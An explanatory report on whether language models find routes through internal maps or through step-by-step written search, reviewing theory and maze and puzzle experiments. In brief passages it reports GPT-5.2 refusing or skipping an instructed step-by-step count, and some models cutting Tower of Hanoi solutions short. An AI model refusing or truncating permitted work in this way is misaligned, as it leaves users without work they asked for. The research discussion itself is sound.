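# What correct routes show about language models: internal maps and step-by-step search

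## What would count as a map, and what as search?

Large language models, which are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text to generate new text, can answer questions about routes, such as which line to take across a city, which door leads to the room with the money, or how many moves separate two cells of a maze. A correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. The model may have an internal representation of the whole layout that it can use for any start and any goal. Or it may work out each route only after it receives the question, by following one link after another until it reaches the goal. Psychologists faced the same problem when studying rats in mazes, long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

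### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt (the input text) into a vector, a long list of numbers. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) describes how a transformer, the type of network behind most current models, processes these vectors. A sequence of layers updates them, and within each layer the vector at one token can retrieve information from the tokens before it. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it yields one new token. The model adds that token to the text and runs again.

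A single forward pass can perform only a limited number of sequential steps because the number of layers is fixed. Models get around this limit by writing a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that comes before the final answer. Each token requires another forward pass, and later passes can use what earlier ones wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a general-purpose system that works this way a reasoning system. Experimenters can cap the length of the chain of thought (a reasoning budget) or rule it out (a direct-answer condition).

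A language model's answer can draw on information about a building from the prompt, the model's weights or its activations. The prompt can describe the building in sentences such as "a corridor joins A and B". The weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections in the network. Training adjusts them, and they then stay the same whatever the prompt contains. Activations are the vectors that the network computes while it processes a particular text.

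The order of the text matters because a model's activations at each token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. If a description of the rooms comes before the question, the activations over that description can't depend on the start or the goal, so the model must have computed any layout they encode before it had a route to find. If the question comes first, the model could encode just the part of the layout needed to answer it.

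It also matters whether a fact comes from the prompt or from training. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) discuss the reversal curse. A model trained on "X is Y's son" often cannot produce "Y is X's parent", although it readily makes the same inference when the sentence is in its prompt. They argue that models store what they learn in training in a form suited to the training task, so a model that learns the way to one object in a maze does not generally learn the way to the others. They do cite cases where models combined facts from separate training documents, usually with low accuracy. Tests on a layout in the prompt and tests on a layout from training therefore measure different abilities, and success on one is weak evidence about the other.

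### Tolman's cognitive map

The American psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the term *cognitive map* in 1948. As Warren (2019) recounts in *Non-Euclidean navigation*, Tolman contrasted a "strip map", in effect one route to a goal, with a "comprehensive map" of the paths and relationships in an environment, which would explain how an animal takes routes it has never run. He also drew on latent learning: rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, yet rushed to the right spots when they came back hungry or thirsty. (Many accounts treat the 1948 paper as a break with behaviourism, a reading that Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, disputes.)

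A correct route may not be evidence of a map, as an experiment by Tolman and his colleagues shows. In 1946 they trained rats to reach a food box by a roundabout elevated path, then blocked that path and offered the rats twelve alleys that fanned out from the start. Thirty-six percent of the rats took the alley that led most directly to the food, while an even spread would have put about 8% in each alley. But Warren points out that a lamp marked the food box throughout, so a rat running towards the light would have chosen the same alley. He accepts that the rats may have learned a place but denies that the result shows a map with distances and angles in it.

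Researchers use "map" in several senses. *Structuring Knowledge with Cognitive Maps and Cognitive Graphs* (Peer, Brunec and colleagues, 2021) reserves "cognitive map" for a representation with coordinates and calls a network of places and paths a "cognitive graph". Qin and his co-authors use "cognitive map" for a structure in language models that they describe as a graph. *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) counts any representation of the relational structure behind a task as a cognitive map if it helps with planning and inference. Two papers can therefore disagree about whether a model has a map even when they agree about what is inside it.

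A *map-like representation* is an internal representation of a layout that serves many start and goal pairs and that the model uses when it answers. It can be a *link graph*, which holds places and the direct connections between them, so whatever uses the graph has to compose any longer route. Warren's example is the London Underground map, which passengers use to combine segments into journeys they have never made, even though it extremely distorts the city above. A map-like representation can also be a *coordinate map*, which gives each place a position, so the direction and distance between any two places can be worked out without retracing links.

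In *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, Chrastil and Warren (2014) describe one intermediate form, the labelled graph, and think human navigation relies mainly on it. The graph's links carry rough lengths and its junctions carry rough angles, but these local measurements need not fit together into one consistent layout.

*In-context search* means working out a route after the question is asked, by following links that the prompt supplies. A model can do this in the text it produces, called *written search*, or inside the layers of the network, where readers don't see the steps.

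### Nine rooms, three systems

Nine rooms stand in a 3 by 3 grid. Eight corridors join them: A-B, B-C, C-F, F-I, A-D, D-E, D-G and G-H.

```
A---B---C
|       |
D---E   F
|       |
G---H   I
```

The shortest route from E to I runs through D, A, B, C and F and takes six moves. It is the only route that doesn't retrace steps. Three quite different systems can give this answer.

A route table has one row for each pair of start and goal, or 72 rows if each direction gets its own. The system finds the finished route from E to I by looking it up in that pair's row.

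A link graph with a search stores only a list of the eight corridors. To answer, the system runs a breadth-first search, which visits all places one step from the start, then all places two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. From E it gets to D after one move, to A and G after two, to B and H after three, to C after four, to F after five and to I after six. The list doesn't include the rooms' positions. Someone who had only the list could draw the rooms in a single row, H G D A B C F I, with E hanging off D, and still get every corridor right.

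A coordinate map puts E at column 2, row 2 and I at column 3, row 3, so I is one column to the right of E and one row down. These positions don't show that the route takes six moves, because they leave out the walls. Without walls, it would take two. Warren notes that, in general, a graph specifies the available routes, while a map with coordinates needs additional operations to derive them. This system must therefore record the corridors as well as the positions, and search them. Using the positions to guide that search may even lead to a dead end. If the system always tries the room closest to the goal, it will go from D to G and then to H, which is right beside I but has no opening into it.

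If a door opens between H and I, the best route from E to I becomes E, D, G, H, I, which takes four moves. The route table still gives six until someone rewrites the row. The link graph gains one entry, and a new search returns four. The coordinate map already had H and I side by side. No position changes, and the system only has to add the door to its record of corridors.

Even before the door opened, the coordinate map showed that rooms H and I are neighbours, which the bare list did not show. By corridor, they are seven moves apart, further than any other two rooms in the building.

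### Four marks of a map-like representation

The example suggests four marks by which to recognise a map-like representation. None of them is sufficient alone.

A map-like representation serves many start and goal pairs. *Exploring the Structure of Spatial Representations* (2016) defines cognitive maps as goal-independent and long-term. The long-term part does not suit language models well, since a model may form a good layout in its activations and lose it when the conversation ends. The part that matters is reuse, which a complete route table lacks. The table has an answer to every question about the nine rooms, but each row serves one question, and a correct row for E to I doesn't show whether the row for G to C is correct. An experimenter can look for *transfer across queries*, in which the model uses what it built or computed for one question about a layout to answer another about the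 same layout.

A map also makes it possible to infer relations that nobody stated. Baumann and Mallot (2023), in *Metric information in cognitive maps*, say that knowledge of routes becomes a map once its owner can infer new routes and shortcuts from the segments. Chrastil and Warren tested this by giving volunteers ten minutes to explore a virtual hedge maze with eight objects, then asking them to walk from one object to another by the shortest way, sometimes with a barrier across the usual path. On successful trials, 62.6% of the direct routes and 90.1% of the detours were ones that the walker had not taken during exploration, which stored routes cannot explain.

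A language model's training text may have contained the answer, so it is hard to know what counts as unstated. Momennejad and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by adapting experiments that psychologists had run on people using only videos and images.

A change to one link should alter every route that it affects, and leave the rest alone. For the nine rooms it is possible to count. There are 36 pairs of rooms if direction does not matter, and the door between H and I shortens the best route for seven of them:

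- H to I falls from seven moves to one.
- G to I and F to H fall from six to two.
- E to I falls from six to four.
- D to I, F to G and C to H fall from five to three.

The distances between the other 29 pairs must stay the same. Five of those pairs, including A and I, gain a second route of the same length, so a fair marker has to accept either route. Someone who edits a single row of a route table gets only one of the seven changed distances right.

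Momennejad and colleagues used the same idea in prompts about a building with a lobby and six rooms. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which holds 10 dollars. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which holds 50 dollars, so the model should choose room 2. They then tell the model that the door of room 3 now leads to room 6 and the door of room 4 to room 5. Room 1 is now the right choice, although rooms 1 and 2 still lead to the same rooms as before.

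Finally, the model must use the representation, so that its answers causally depend on it. Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a simple model that reads a quantity such as position from a network's internal states, and it recovers the column and row of each room. This shows that the positions are present in the activations, but the model may still get its answers from somewhere else. To find out, the researcher has to change the internal state and see how the answers change. If the model relies on a link graph, erasing its internal record of the corridor D-E should remove every route between room E and the other eight rooms from its answers, but leave the routes among those eight unchanged. Qin and colleagues ran interventions of this general kind on family relationships by replacing internal states from one prompt with those from another.

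A route table also passes this test, because overwriting a row changes the answer to that row's question. But it changes only that answer, whereas a change to a map can alter the answers to many route questions.

| | Serves many pairs | Yields unstated relations | One changed link alters every affected route | Answers depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route table | No, one row per question | No | No, each row needs its own correction | Yes, one row at a time |
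| Link graph with search | Yes | New routes, but not direction or straight-line distance | Yes, if each search starts afresh | Yes |
| Coordinate map with corridors | Yes | New routes, direction and straight-line distance | Yes, once the record of corridors changes | Yes |

The last column is accurate only because all three systems are invented and defined to answer from their stores. Whether a real language model does so has to be tested, and this is usually the hardest of the four questions to answer.

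If the prompt lists the corridors, a model can use that list for many questions, compose new routes and account for the new door by rereading the text each time. Its behaviour then shows the first three marks, even though the prompt may be the only lasting record of the layout. Its answers alone cannot show whether the model also has an internal link graph.

### What a system stores and when it composes routes

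The choice between "map" and "search" combines two separate questions: what the system stores (finished routes, links or positions) and whether it assembles a route before or after being asked for one.

Qin and colleagues name two ways of combining relationships. In retrospective composition, the model stores each relationship as a link and combines links when a question requires it. In prospective composition, the model combines relationships as it reads, giving each new item a location in an internal coordinate system. It can then use relationships several steps long without going back through the steps between. They compare prospective composition to path integration, in which an animal tracks its position by adding up its own movements.

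In the nine-room example, a correct answer does not show whether a model composes prospectively or retrospectively. Suppose the prompt gives each corridor a compass direction and says the rooms are of equal size. A model that composes prospectively assigns each room a position as it reads, so by the last sentence it has placed H and I next to each other. A model that composes retrospectively stores the eight links and their directions. When asked where room I is relative to H, it adds up the seven steps between them (west, north, north, east, east, south, south). The steps north and south cancel, as do the step west and one step east, which puts I one room east of H. Both models answer correctly, and both would have done so before anyone opened the door.

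What a system stores does not determine when it composes routes. A system with a link graph could compute all 72 routes in advance and store them. It would then answer like a route table, giving the old six moves for E to I until it recomputed. Peer and colleagues consider the possibility that people who know a place well do something similar, storing the paths between key locations and retrieving them instead of computing them each time. By contrast, the coordinate map in the example has its directions ready before a question is asked, but not its routes.

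Evidence that a model searched is evidence about when it composed the route, but not much evidence about what it searched through. The model could have searched the text of the prompt, a link graph in its activations, or knowledge of a layout in its weights. People and animals that have maps may search them too.

Chains of thought make it hard to tell even when a map is made. Qin and colleagues point out that the tokens a model writes while it reasons produce internal states of their own, and that the model can retrieve information from those states when it writes later tokens, just as it can from the prompt. A model given the list of eight corridors might begin its answer by drawing the 3 by 3 grid, then trace the route from E to I. It would have made the map after the question arrived, during its search.

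## How does a model find a route by writing out its steps?

Writing out steps lets a model do more sequential computation than one forward pass allows, because each written token becomes input to the first layer. A result computed in the upper layers, too late for the lower layers to use, is then available to every layer in the next pass. A model with 32 layers that writes 100 tokens before it answers can run a computation through more than 3,000 layers in sequence, compared with 32 for a direct answer.

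The text also serves as a memory. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes how theorists use this memory to make a transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes down the machine's state and its changes to the tape. It finds the machine's current place on the tape by adding up the movements it has written so far. A route search needs to record much less, only the rooms it has reached and how it reached them.

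### A written search in nine rooms

Suppose the prompt lists the eight corridors of the nine-room building and asks for the shortest route from A to I. A breadth-first search reaches the rooms in the order A; B, D; C, E, G; F, H; I. A model might write it like this:

```
Start: A
1 move:  B (from A), D (from A)
2 moves: C (from B), E (from D), G (from D)
3 moves: F (from C), H (from G)
4 moves: I (from F), which is the goal
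Back from the goal: I, F, C, B, A
Route: A, B, C, F, I
```

To write the line for three moves, the model takes the rooms on the line above and looks up their corridors. C has corridors to B and F. B is already in the text, so only F is new. E has a corridor only to D, which is also in the text, so it adds nothing. G has corridors to D and H, and H is new. To write each line, the model needs only the list of corridors and the record of rooms already visited. The "from" notes let it trace the route back at the end.

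The building has no loops, so the record of visited rooms only stops the search from turning back. If someone opens the door between H and I, the eight outer rooms form a ring, and a search without this record could keep going round it.

The search lists each room once and checks each corridor twice, once from each end. For a route of four moves, that means listing nine rooms and making 16 corridor checks. A square grid with ten rooms on a side and every door open has 100 rooms and 180 corridors. With twenty rooms on a side, it has 400 rooms and 760 corridors, but the shortest route between opposite corners only about doubles, from 18 moves to 38. So unless the goal is close to the start, the amount of searching depends more on the size of the building than on the length of the route.

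### How much writing does a search need?

Theorists usually study reachability, also called graph connectivity, which is a simpler problem than finding a route. The task is to decide, from a list of links, whether any path leads from one place to another. A system that always finds a route when one exists can also do this, so limits on solving reachability also apply to route finding.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what a transformer can do as the number of written steps grows with the length of the input, n. For links that run one way, their results come to this:

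| Written steps | Can a transformer solve reachability? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| In proportion to the logarithm of n (about 10 steps for 1,000 tokens) | No |
| In proportion to n | Not settled by these results, though the transformer gains other abilities, such as imitating any machine with a fixed number of states |
| In proportion to n² | Yes, by imitating an efficient search |

The "no" answers concern inputs of unlimited length and depend on conjectures in complexity theory that most researchers believe but nobody has proved. The "yes" answer means that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. It also assumes small changes to the standard architecture and an idealised form of attention, the operation by which one token retrieves information from others.

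A fixed number of layers may be enough for real layouts, because their size is limited. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) describes a transformer that works out whether one place can be reached from another without writing out any steps. It first records which places have a direct link. Each later round joins pairs of paths end to end, which gives all the paths of up to two links, then four, then eight. Because each round doubles the reach and takes two layers, n places need 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. Nine rooms would take 26 layers, 128 would take 32, and 80 layers would be enough for about 2.1 billion. By the end, the network holds the answer for every pair of places and looks up the pair in the question.

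This construction is theoretical. The input has to be a complete table of which places connect, followed by n³ blank tokens as working space for n places, or about 2.1 million blanks for 128 places. Some parts of the network must also see later tokens, which ordinary language models don't allow. Still, the construction shows that the theory does not rule out a model searching for a route through a small building inside its layers. The theory does predict that a model of fixed depth will fail as buildings grow. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) supports this by showing that depth that grows with the logarithm of the input size is enough to determine connectivity and, if a standard conjecture holds, necessary.

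*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a minimum for how much a model must write to find a route in the worst case. The proof doesn't rely on unproved conjectures, and it applies to an idealised transformer in which each attention head takes information from exactly one token. The amount of writing must grow at least in proportion to the number of links times the logarithm of the number of places. The logarithm appears because each link is described by naming its places in binary digits, and larger layouts need longer names. Breadth-first search achieves this minimum to within a constant factor, so no other method could shorten the writing by more than a constant factor.

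Amiri and colleagues also trained transformers on random layouts of 5 to 35 places with one-way links and no loops. The models were perfect at every size with a written search, but without written steps they beat chance only on very small layouts.

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, reach a similar minimum from a different simplifying assumption, that a transformer producing one token can carry only a limited amount of information from the earlier part of the text to the later part. Under that limit, the number of tokens written must grow at least in proportion to the number of links. A search that writes down which places it has visited and which it still has to explore needs at most on the order of n² tokens for n places. Far fewer tokens are needed if every place has just one exit. Following ten links then takes ten tokens, however long the list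 is, because there is nothing to search.

Tomlinson and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, using layouts of 5 to 101 places with up to three times as many links. For each size, they asked 250 questions with the answer yes and 250 with the answer no. With reasoning switched off, accuracy quickly fell to chance as the layouts grew. With reasoning on, accuracy was nearly perfect at all three effort levels, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the size of the layout. A search would produce this growth, but OpenAI hides the model's reasoning. When they had the model reason in visible text instead, telling it to think step by step was enough to make it carry out a graph search.

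But a model may not follow a method even if it works in theory. In the same study, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a string contained more ones than zeros. When it was told to count them one at a time in visible text, it often refused or gave a wrong total without writing out the count.

### Teaching models to write searches

Some researchers have trained models directly on written searches. An early example is Searchformer, which Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) describe in *Beyond A\**. They used searches by A\*, an algorithm that explores the most promising place first. It scores each place by adding the number of moves taken to reach it to an estimate of the moves left. In a maze, the estimate is the number of columns plus the number of rows between that place and the goal, ignoring walls.

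A\* needs positions to compute its estimate, so it uses some of the information in a coordinate map. In the nine-room building, the estimate doesn't help guide the search from A to I, because every room scores 4.

Lehnert and colleagues turned each run of A\* into text. Each line recorded a place the algorithm had added to its list or finished with, giving the place's coordinates and the two parts of its score. They trained transformers of 15 million to 175 million parameters (adjustable weights) from scratch, some to write the search followed by the route and others to write only the route. With 100,000 training examples or fewer, the route-only models got much worse, while the search-writing models still performed well. The smallest search-writing model outperformed a much larger route-only one. On more than 90% of test mazes, the search-writing models reproduced the algorithm's text exactly,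 though it was thousands of tokens long.

In the second stage of training, the researchers moved away from imitation. They sampled many searches from a trained model, kept those that were shorter than the original and still ended in a best route, and trained the model on them. The resulting model, Searchformer, found a best solution to 93.7% of new puzzles in Sokoban, a game in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares. It used up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the A\* program it had learned from.

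*Stream of Search*, by Gandhi and colleagues, appeared in the same year and also trained models from scratch on searches written as text. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Semantics* that neither project checked in detail whether its trained models wrote valid searches.

A model's accuracy on grids larger than those it trained on depends heavily on which steps it writes out. In *How Language Models Extrapolate Outside the Training Data*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained models on 50,000 grids of up to 10 by 10 cells, each with only one valid path, and tested them on 3,000 grids of up to 20 by 20. Models that gave the route directly were right 19.0% of the time. Models that first wrote out the steps of the correct path were right about 26% of the time. Other models wrote out a branching search, including moves that led nowhere, and then traced the path back.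 The best version of these was right 76.5% of the time.

The middle group shows why a chain of thought is not always a search. To write the correct path one step at a time, a model has to choose correctly at every fork before it has explored either branch. The branching text that Kim and colleagues call a "cognitive map" is a written search by this report's definitions, because the model produces it for one start and one goal.

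Long searches are harder because the model has to find the few lines it needs among everything it has already written. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, address this by showing the model only one small block of text at a time. In their system, Chain of Computation, the model reads a block, writes new blocks to an outside memory, and moves on to the next. For mazes, the memory is a stack, where the last block in is the first one out, so the model searches depth-first, following one branch to its end before trying another.

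They trained one small model on mazes without loops, measuring 11 by 11, 21 by 21 and 31 by 31 cells, and ran 150 searches on new mazes of each size. Searches covered an average of about 26 places in the smallest mazes and 242 in the largest. The model failed once in 450 searches. Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose language model about 778 times as large, completed none of them, whether it worked inside the same system or kept the whole search in its own text. It usually went wrong at the first step.

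The comparison favours the small model because it had trained on exactly this task and format. The outside memory also helped by keeping track of which branch to try next, so the model never had to. In an earlier version for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the model had to calculate the position of the next block itself, and its success rate averaged 92% with 5% of the training examples held back. Most failures came from arithmetic with numbers it had not seen. When a stack replaced this calculation, a newly trained model solved every puzzle of up to 20 disks.

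### Does the written text do the work?

A model can write a valid search and a correct route without using the search to find the route. It might have worked out the route in its layers and written the search only because its training rewarded such text. Researchers can test this by altering the written search and seeing whether the route changes.

If a model relies on the search it writes out, changing that text should change its answers. An experimenter could stop a search from A after "C, E, G" and ask for a route. The model should then do worse on the route to I, which the search hasn't reached, than on the route to G. The experimenter could also insert a false entry, "I (from H)", which should lead the model to give the route A, D, G, H, I, even though it goes through a wall. Replacing the whole search with one from another building, or with a row of dots, should make the model perform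 about as well as if it had written nothing.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have rejected the false entry after checking it against the list of corridors in the prompt, which would be a sign of careful searching. The test is more informative if the experimenter also removes that list, so that the model has only its written steps to rely on.

Limiting the length of the text comes close to the first test. Tomlinson and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning and told the model to reason in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. With 50 or 100 words, the model recovered only part of the accuracy it had lost on larger layouts, but with 200 its answers were nearly perfect even with 101 places. This differs from cutting a search off halfway, because the prompt stated the limit and the model could choose what to leave out. The results show that the model needs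 to write something, but not whether what it writes has to be true.

Meaningless text, such as a row of dots, can sometimes help, because the extra tokens give the network more room to compute in parallel. Amiri and colleagues found limits to this when they studied the problem of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. In their idealised transformer, a running tally solves the problem with text about as long as the string, but a row of dots would have to grow faster than any fixed power of the string's length. Their trained models also gained much less from dots than from a tally. Each dot is the same whatever the previous pass computed, so a row of dots doesn't add serial steps the way informative text does.

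The most surprising evidence comes from Valmeekam and colleagues, who replaced the text during training. They trained 500-million-parameter models from scratch on 30 by 30 mazes, using A\* searches in nearly the same format as Searchformer's. The format is strict enough for a program to check every step. Models trained only on correct searches still wrote invalid ones before correct routes. That alone is fairly weak evidence, since one bad line among hundreds can make a search invalid.

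They then shuffled the training data so that each maze came with the search for a different maze. Models trained this way did about as well as those trained on the right searches, and better on kinds of maze absent from training. Both did much better than models trained to give only the route. So the text helped the models, but they can't have been following the search it appears to describe.

*Position* (2025), an essay by members of the same group, adds that accuracy is high when the training searches are all correct or all swapped, and falls when the data mix the two. If the content of the searches made no difference, mixing them should not lower accuracy. Perhaps the models benefit from writing a consistent kind of text, whether or not it describes the maze they are given. Nobody has shown what models trained on swapped searches compute while they write.

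These results don't establish that written searches generally contribute nothing to the answer. The mazes were all the same size, and in theory a network can solve layouts of limited size without writing a search. In the experiments by Amiri and colleagues, by contrast, models that didn't write out steps did no better than chance on all but the smallest layouts. The two studies differ in model size, form of layout and research question, so they don't contradict each other. But the swapped searches show that an improvement in answers after writing out steps doesn't prove that the model followed those steps.

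Valmeekam and colleagues trained models further with rewards for correct answers, a kind of reinforcement learning that many current reasoning models also go through. The routes improved, but the searches became no more valid overall, and in some cases validity fell as accuracy rose. One would expect this from a reward that depends only on the final answer.

They also found that the length of the text had little to do with how hard a maze was. GPT-5.2's reasoning grew steadily longer on larger layouts, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with that finding, because the mazes here varied in difficulty on a grid of fixed size. A larger layout takes a longer description, which may partly explain the longer reasoning.

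For large general-purpose models the evidence is less clear. Valmeekam and colleagues cite several studies which conclude that reasoning in ordinary language can be unreliable even when it looks coherent. They object that those studies have no agreed standard for a correct step, so the verdict depends on the judgment of a person or another language model. Routes avoid this problem because a program can check whether "F (from C)" matches a corridor in the list. This check shows only whether the text is accurate. To learn whether the model used a line, researchers have to change that line and see whether the route changes.

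The design of Chain of Computation largely avoids the question. The model sees one block at a time and keeps nothing from earlier blocks, so one step can affect the next only through the outside memory. If someone altered a block on the stack, the search would continue from the altered block. A model using an ordinary chain of thought isn't certain to continue from an altered step, because it can return to the full description of the building at every token.

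## What does accuracy under different reasoning budgets show?

Researchers need access to a model's written steps to change them, and some companies, including OpenAI, hide their models' reasoning. Outsiders can still control roughly how much a model writes by choosing an effort level or capping the number of tokens. If a model needs a written search to find routes, it should get fewer of them right when it can write less.

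### Mazes at three levels of effort

Rodríguez Salgado (2026) tried this in *From Pixels to BFS* on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, using MazeBench, a set of 110 computer-generated pictures of mazes on square grids. Each picture shows a player, a treasure, usually some walls and sometimes traps. The route must avoid both walls and traps. The core set has 100 mazes of up to 13 by 13 tiles, and the other ten are harder mazes of 20 by 20.

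The model has to report whether a route exists, how long the shortest one is, and which moves it takes. A maze counts as solved only if all three answers are right, and the moves must match a route on the benchmark's list of shortest routes. In 28 of the 100 core mazes, the treasure is out of reach, and the model solves those by reporting that there is no route.

| Model and effort level | Core mazes solved (of 100) | Tokens per solved maze | Tokens per maze attempted |
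|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, none | 15 | 668 | about 100 |
| GPT-5.5, low | 92 | 1,096 | about 1,010 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 96 | 2,172 | about 2,090 |
| GPT-5.4, none | 12 | 782 | about 90 |
| GPT-5.4, low | 85 | 1,710 | about 1,450 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 91 | 2,913 | about 2,650 |

The benchmark measures efficiency as tokens per solved maze, which is the total number of tokens in a run divided by the number of successes. This figure rises when a model fails often, even if the model generated very few tokens. The last column divides the same totals by 100 and better reflects how much each model generated.

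With reasoning off, easy mazes raised both models' totals. Each model solved all eight mazes in a group of almost empty grids, where the route is a straight line. On the other 92 mazes, GPT-5.5 solved seven and GPT-5.4 solved four. A program that always answered "no route" would correctly answer the 28 mazes that have none, without looking at the pictures. GPT-5.4 had the opposite bias and claimed a route in 25 of those 28.

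Low reasoning effort greatly improved accuracy, and medium effort solved only a few more mazes. Rodríguez Salgado argues that the models can evidently read the pictures, since they solved the near-empty grids without reasoning, so their failures on the other mazes must come from planning. But an almost empty grid mainly tests whether a model can locate the player and the treasure. In a 9 by 9 maze with walls on a quarter of its tiles, a model must place about 20 walls correctly, and it may need to write tokens to do that as well as to plan.

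### Are the models searching by brute force?

Rodríguez Salgado concludes that all the models first copy the picture into a grid of text, then search the grid by brute force, trying out paths step by step. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, misread an 8 by 8 maze as 10 by 10 and searched the wrong grid. It wrote down what was in each row, tried a route, ran into a wall, tried some others, counted the moves in each and settled on an 11-move route.

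Opus 4.6 searched in writing by comparing a handful of complete routes. Despite the paper's title, this isn't a breadth-first search, which would work outwards from the start. The trace also includes the row-by-row copy, which is close to a coordinate map. The model wrote this copy after receiving the question and then searched it.

The visible traces come mainly from Claude models, which solved between 2 and 31 of the 100 core mazes. The reasoning of the GPT models that solved over 90 is hidden, so the claim that they used brute-force search is inferred from scores and token counts. Even a visible trace may not be what produced the answer, as the experiments with swapped searches showed.

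In another experiment, Rodríguez Salgado separated reading the picture from finding the route by replacing each picture with a correct text grid, in which one character stands for each tile. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 6 solved mazes to 80, and Claude Opus 4.7 from 31 to 90. Sonnet's two scores also differ in effort level, because it solved the 6 pictures with thinking off and the 80 grids at low effort. At low effort it solved only 2 pictures, so its gain at the same effort level is larger, from 2 to 80.

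So the Claude models mostly struggled with the pictures, and a bigger budget doesn't help a model that has misread the maze. On pictures, Opus 4.7 used 22% more tokens at medium effort than at low effort and solved two fewer mazes. The experiment reveals less about how the models found routes once they had the grids, because it didn't test text grids with reasoning switched off. That test would have shown how many of the 80 and 90 solved mazes depended on written steps.

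Rodríguez Salgado also tried a prompt that told models to trace the path visually, as a person would, instead of turning the maze into text or searching it step by step. GPT-5.4 at low effort solved 17 of 20 mazes with this prompt and 19 with the usual one. The difference is too small to mean much, and outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5.4 followed the instruction. Sonnet 4.6 visibly didn't follow it, since it began listing walls row by row. That shows what Sonnet tends to do, but it doesn't prove that Sonnet has no other method.

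The effort levels don't mean the same thing for different models. With effort set to none, GPT-5.5 wrote about 100 tokens per maze, which leaves little room for anything but the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 910 tokens per maze with thinking off, so its "none" setting did not test direct answers. Google's Gemini models reason by default, and Rodríguez Salgado could not switch this off. Gemini 3 Flash used a median of 7,861 hidden tokens per maze. Comparing budgets is therefore much more reliable within one model than across several.

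Rodríguez Salgado also treats the range in tokens used per solved maze, from 1,096 for GPT-5.5 at low effort to 15,171 for Gemini 3 Flash, as a sign that the models don't plan as people do. Rodríguez Salgado assumes that people trace these mazes in seconds but reports no human times, and people may search step by step too.

### When an output limit looks like a reasoning limit

GPT-5.5 at medium effort solved four of the ten 20 by 20 mazes. For three of those four, it correctly answered that no route exists, so it found an accepted route in only one of the seven mazes that have one. Rodríguez Salgado says it failed on the others because long routes need more searching than the limit of 8,192 output tokens per maze allows.

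| Shortest route in moves | Result for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| 28 | Right length, but the moves matched no accepted route |
| 30 | Right length, but the moves matched no accepted route |
| 32 | Reached the token limit |
| 37 | Solved |
| 40 | Reached the token limit |
| 41 | Reported that there was no route |
| 42 | Right length, but the moves matched no accepted route |

Only two of the six failures clearly fit the explanation. Route length doesn't explain the failures either, since GPT-5.5 solved a maze with a 37-move route but failed on mazes with routes of 28, 30 and 32 moves.

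At least one of the three answers with the right length may be correct. The benchmark accepts at most 50 shortest routes for each maze, and a maze with open areas can have many more, so a model could give a valid shortest route and still fail. Even an empty 5 by 5 grid has 70 shortest routes between opposite corners. Replaying the moves on the maze would show whether each answer is valid.

Researchers had argued about a similar problem. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle in increasing sizes. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Beyond a certain size, each model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Close to that size, the models also began to write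 less, though most were far below their limits (64,000 tokens for the Claude and DeepSeek models).

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the experiment had confused limits on output with limits on reasoning. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for the full solution with 12 disks but not with 15, which takes 32,767 moves. Some models stopped partway and wrote that they were keeping the answer short. When asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models did very well in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Lawsen also objected to the scoring of a puzzle about ferrying people across a river. Its larger versions had no solution, and a model scored zero on them even if it correctly answered that they had none.

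Lawsen wrote the comment largely with Claude Opus and later said it was a joke full of errors, The Decoder reported. Some of the criticism was still sound. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the river puzzles that had no solution.

Shojaee and colleagues kept their main conclusion, and their remaining evidence is harder to explain by output limits. The models started to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves, or roughly 1,300 and 2,600 tokens by Lawsen's estimate. With eight disks, the first wrong move came after about 40 moves, when most of the token budget was still unused. The program for 15 disks doesn't show that the models could have carried out the moves, because writing down a famous algorithm is a different task from following it. When the prompt included the algorithm, the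 models still failed at about the same sizes.

Later experiments tried to remove output length as a factor. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used puzzles with at most eight disks and set a budget of 30,000 tokens, more than puzzles of that size had needed in the earlier study. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so that no single reply had to be long.

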